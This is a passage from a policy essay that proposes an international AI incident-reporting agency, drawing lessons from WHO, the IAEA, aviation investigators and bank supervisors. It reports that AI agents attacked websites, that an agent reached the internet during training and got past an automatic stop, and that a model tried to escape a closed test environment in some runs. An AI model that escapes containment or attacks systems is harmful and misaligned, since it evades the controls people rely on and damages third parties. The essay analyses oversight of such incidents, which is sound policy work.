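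An AI agency should therefore also take reports from likely victims, such as website owners and cloud companies, much as WHO collects news of outbreaks from unofficial sources. These reports could help with an attack like the one in July, but would not have helped in September.

Speed is a more basic problem. The July attack lasted about 60 hours and involved hundreds of agents, according to the complaint. Under rules copied from the Regulations, a government that used its full 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification would have told the agency about 12 hours after the attack ended. The repaired version would have done little better, because OpenAI's deadline would have started only when Hugging Face called. An international agency cannot direct the response in the first hours of a fast incident, but it can make developers agree in advance on when to stop a run, and it can test whether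 they are able to stop it.

OpenAI now says that a training job will stop automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The September run was also supposed to stop automatically. OpenAI announced in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

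Competition also gives companies a reason for silence that governments mostly lack, because a developer may welcome a rival's pause in training, while a country usually has reason to worry about a neighbour's outbreak. OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it had an interest in stressing the disadvantage. The disadvantage is still real, and an agency could reduce it by leaving the developer's name out of its first notice, so that rivals could only guess which company was involved.

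The first notice could also leave out the dangerous details. Other developers could test whether their own training systems could reach the internet without knowing how the agent had got out. OpenAI identified the weakness in its public notice while it was still validating the repair. It had paused training by then, but unless it had warned other developers privately, any with the same weakness learned of it when everyone else did.

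Finally, AI companies deliberately provoke much of the behaviour that would worry an agency. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by AI models in late September. Some came from tests meant to make models misbehave. In one set of tests, where the tasks were impossible without escaping a closed environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

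In public health, a laboratory that infects cells with a virus has not caused an outbreak, but it has a serious problem if the virus leaves the building. The agency could likewise require a report when a model gets past a control that the developer was relying on. Failed attempts during tests could be described in research papers instead. The September incident would require a report under this rule.

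### Likenesses to an outbreak

The people who acknowledged the alert in September could not have known at first whether the agent had done anything besides talk to a chatbot. Doctors in Wuhan were similarly unsure whether their patients had infected anyone. Investigators may not settle such questions quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in late September that the company's wider review of incidents had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Mills. A rule that requires waiting for a finished investigation would therefore fail with AI for the same reason as in health.

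Whoever reports an incident first is also penalized for it. The California Attorney General cites OpenAI's admission that it learned of the July attack from the victim as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. A prosecutor is entitled to do that, and the public has an interest in knowing how the attack happened. But lawyers at other developers will have noticed, just as finance ministers noticed what happened to southern Africa after South Africa reported Omicron. The law could make a prompt first report inadmissible in court while still letting prosecutors use the logs and other evidence behind it. The developer would then gain nothing by staying silent, and would still be liable for the damage.

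AI incidents also cross borders. Mills lists one in which OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website. Australia could not have inspected the company or stopped the training run, so it depended on a warning from the United States. African and Asian governments similarly depended on what China told WHO in January 2020.

These similarities mostly concern incentives, so the health lessons about starting the reporting clock early, accepting incomplete reports and protecting those who make them should carry over. Lessons about institutions carry over less well, because the differences mostly concern who has the evidence and how quickly incidents unfold. A national focal point and a committee that meets by teleconference suit a disease that takes days to pass between people, but they would be too slow for hundreds of agents attacking at once.

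The September incident is also a biased test, because such a timeline can't be drawn up for an incident that a company has kept secret. OpenAI disclosed this one while lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, two months after an attack that had already damaged its reputation. It might have disclosed less in a quieter year, and a less prominent developer might have disclosed nothing.

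### Nuclear, aviation and financial bodies as alternatives

If health institutions are too slow and too dependent on governments, perhaps drafters should start from another field. The nuclear model is attractive because frontier AI also involves a few large facilities and a danger that justifies inspecting them before anything goes wrong. Inspectors modelled on the IAEA's could have tested OpenAI's network restrictions before the September training run began, which an agency modelled on WHO would not have done.

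The recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI treaty on the same terms would exempt the two countries where most frontier developers are based. Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for, because the properties of uranium do not change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

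Aviation handles the problem of private evidence better. Airliners must carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, so investigators do not have to rely on the airline's account of what happened. Tamper-evident logs could serve the same purpose for AI. With such logs, investigators could have explained why OpenAI's automatic stop failed, and other developers could have checked their own automatic stops.

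The drawback is that air accident investigators normally arrive after the event is over. They have 30 days to send a preliminary report on a serious accident. For the September incident, that deadline would have fallen on 20 October, 19 days after OpenAI resumed training. Regulators also certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, but a model can cause harm during training, before there is a finished product to certify.

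Financial supervision is probably the closest match to the September incident. Large banks are private, compete with each other, and can collapse in hours. Supervisors station examiners inside them and keep early problems confidential, since a public warning could start a run. An examiner at OpenAI could have learned of the alert the same day.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that such examiners can use good access to find problems, but still need superiors who are willing to act. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning, much faster than any health committee has acted. But when the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved problems that supervisors had already identified. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they knew.

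National authorities have the power to close a bank. International bodies, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, set standards and help supervisors cooperate, but they cannot order a bank to do anything. An AI agency modeled on them would have good standards but no means of its own to investigate OpenAI.

The drafter should therefore choose a model for each function. Nuclear inspection is a suitable model for checks before training, and bank supervision for a permanent presence inside developers. Aviation is the best model for investigating failures and correcting them across an industry. Health is still the best model for collecting reports from many kinds of sources, warning every country and declaring an emergency, provided that companies report directly.

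Governments would find it easier to agree on separate bodies for these functions than on one powerful agency. But if the functions were split, an examiner who saw an alert at OpenAI might assume that somebody else had warned Australia. Either way, one office should have the duty to receive the first report and pass it on, day or night.
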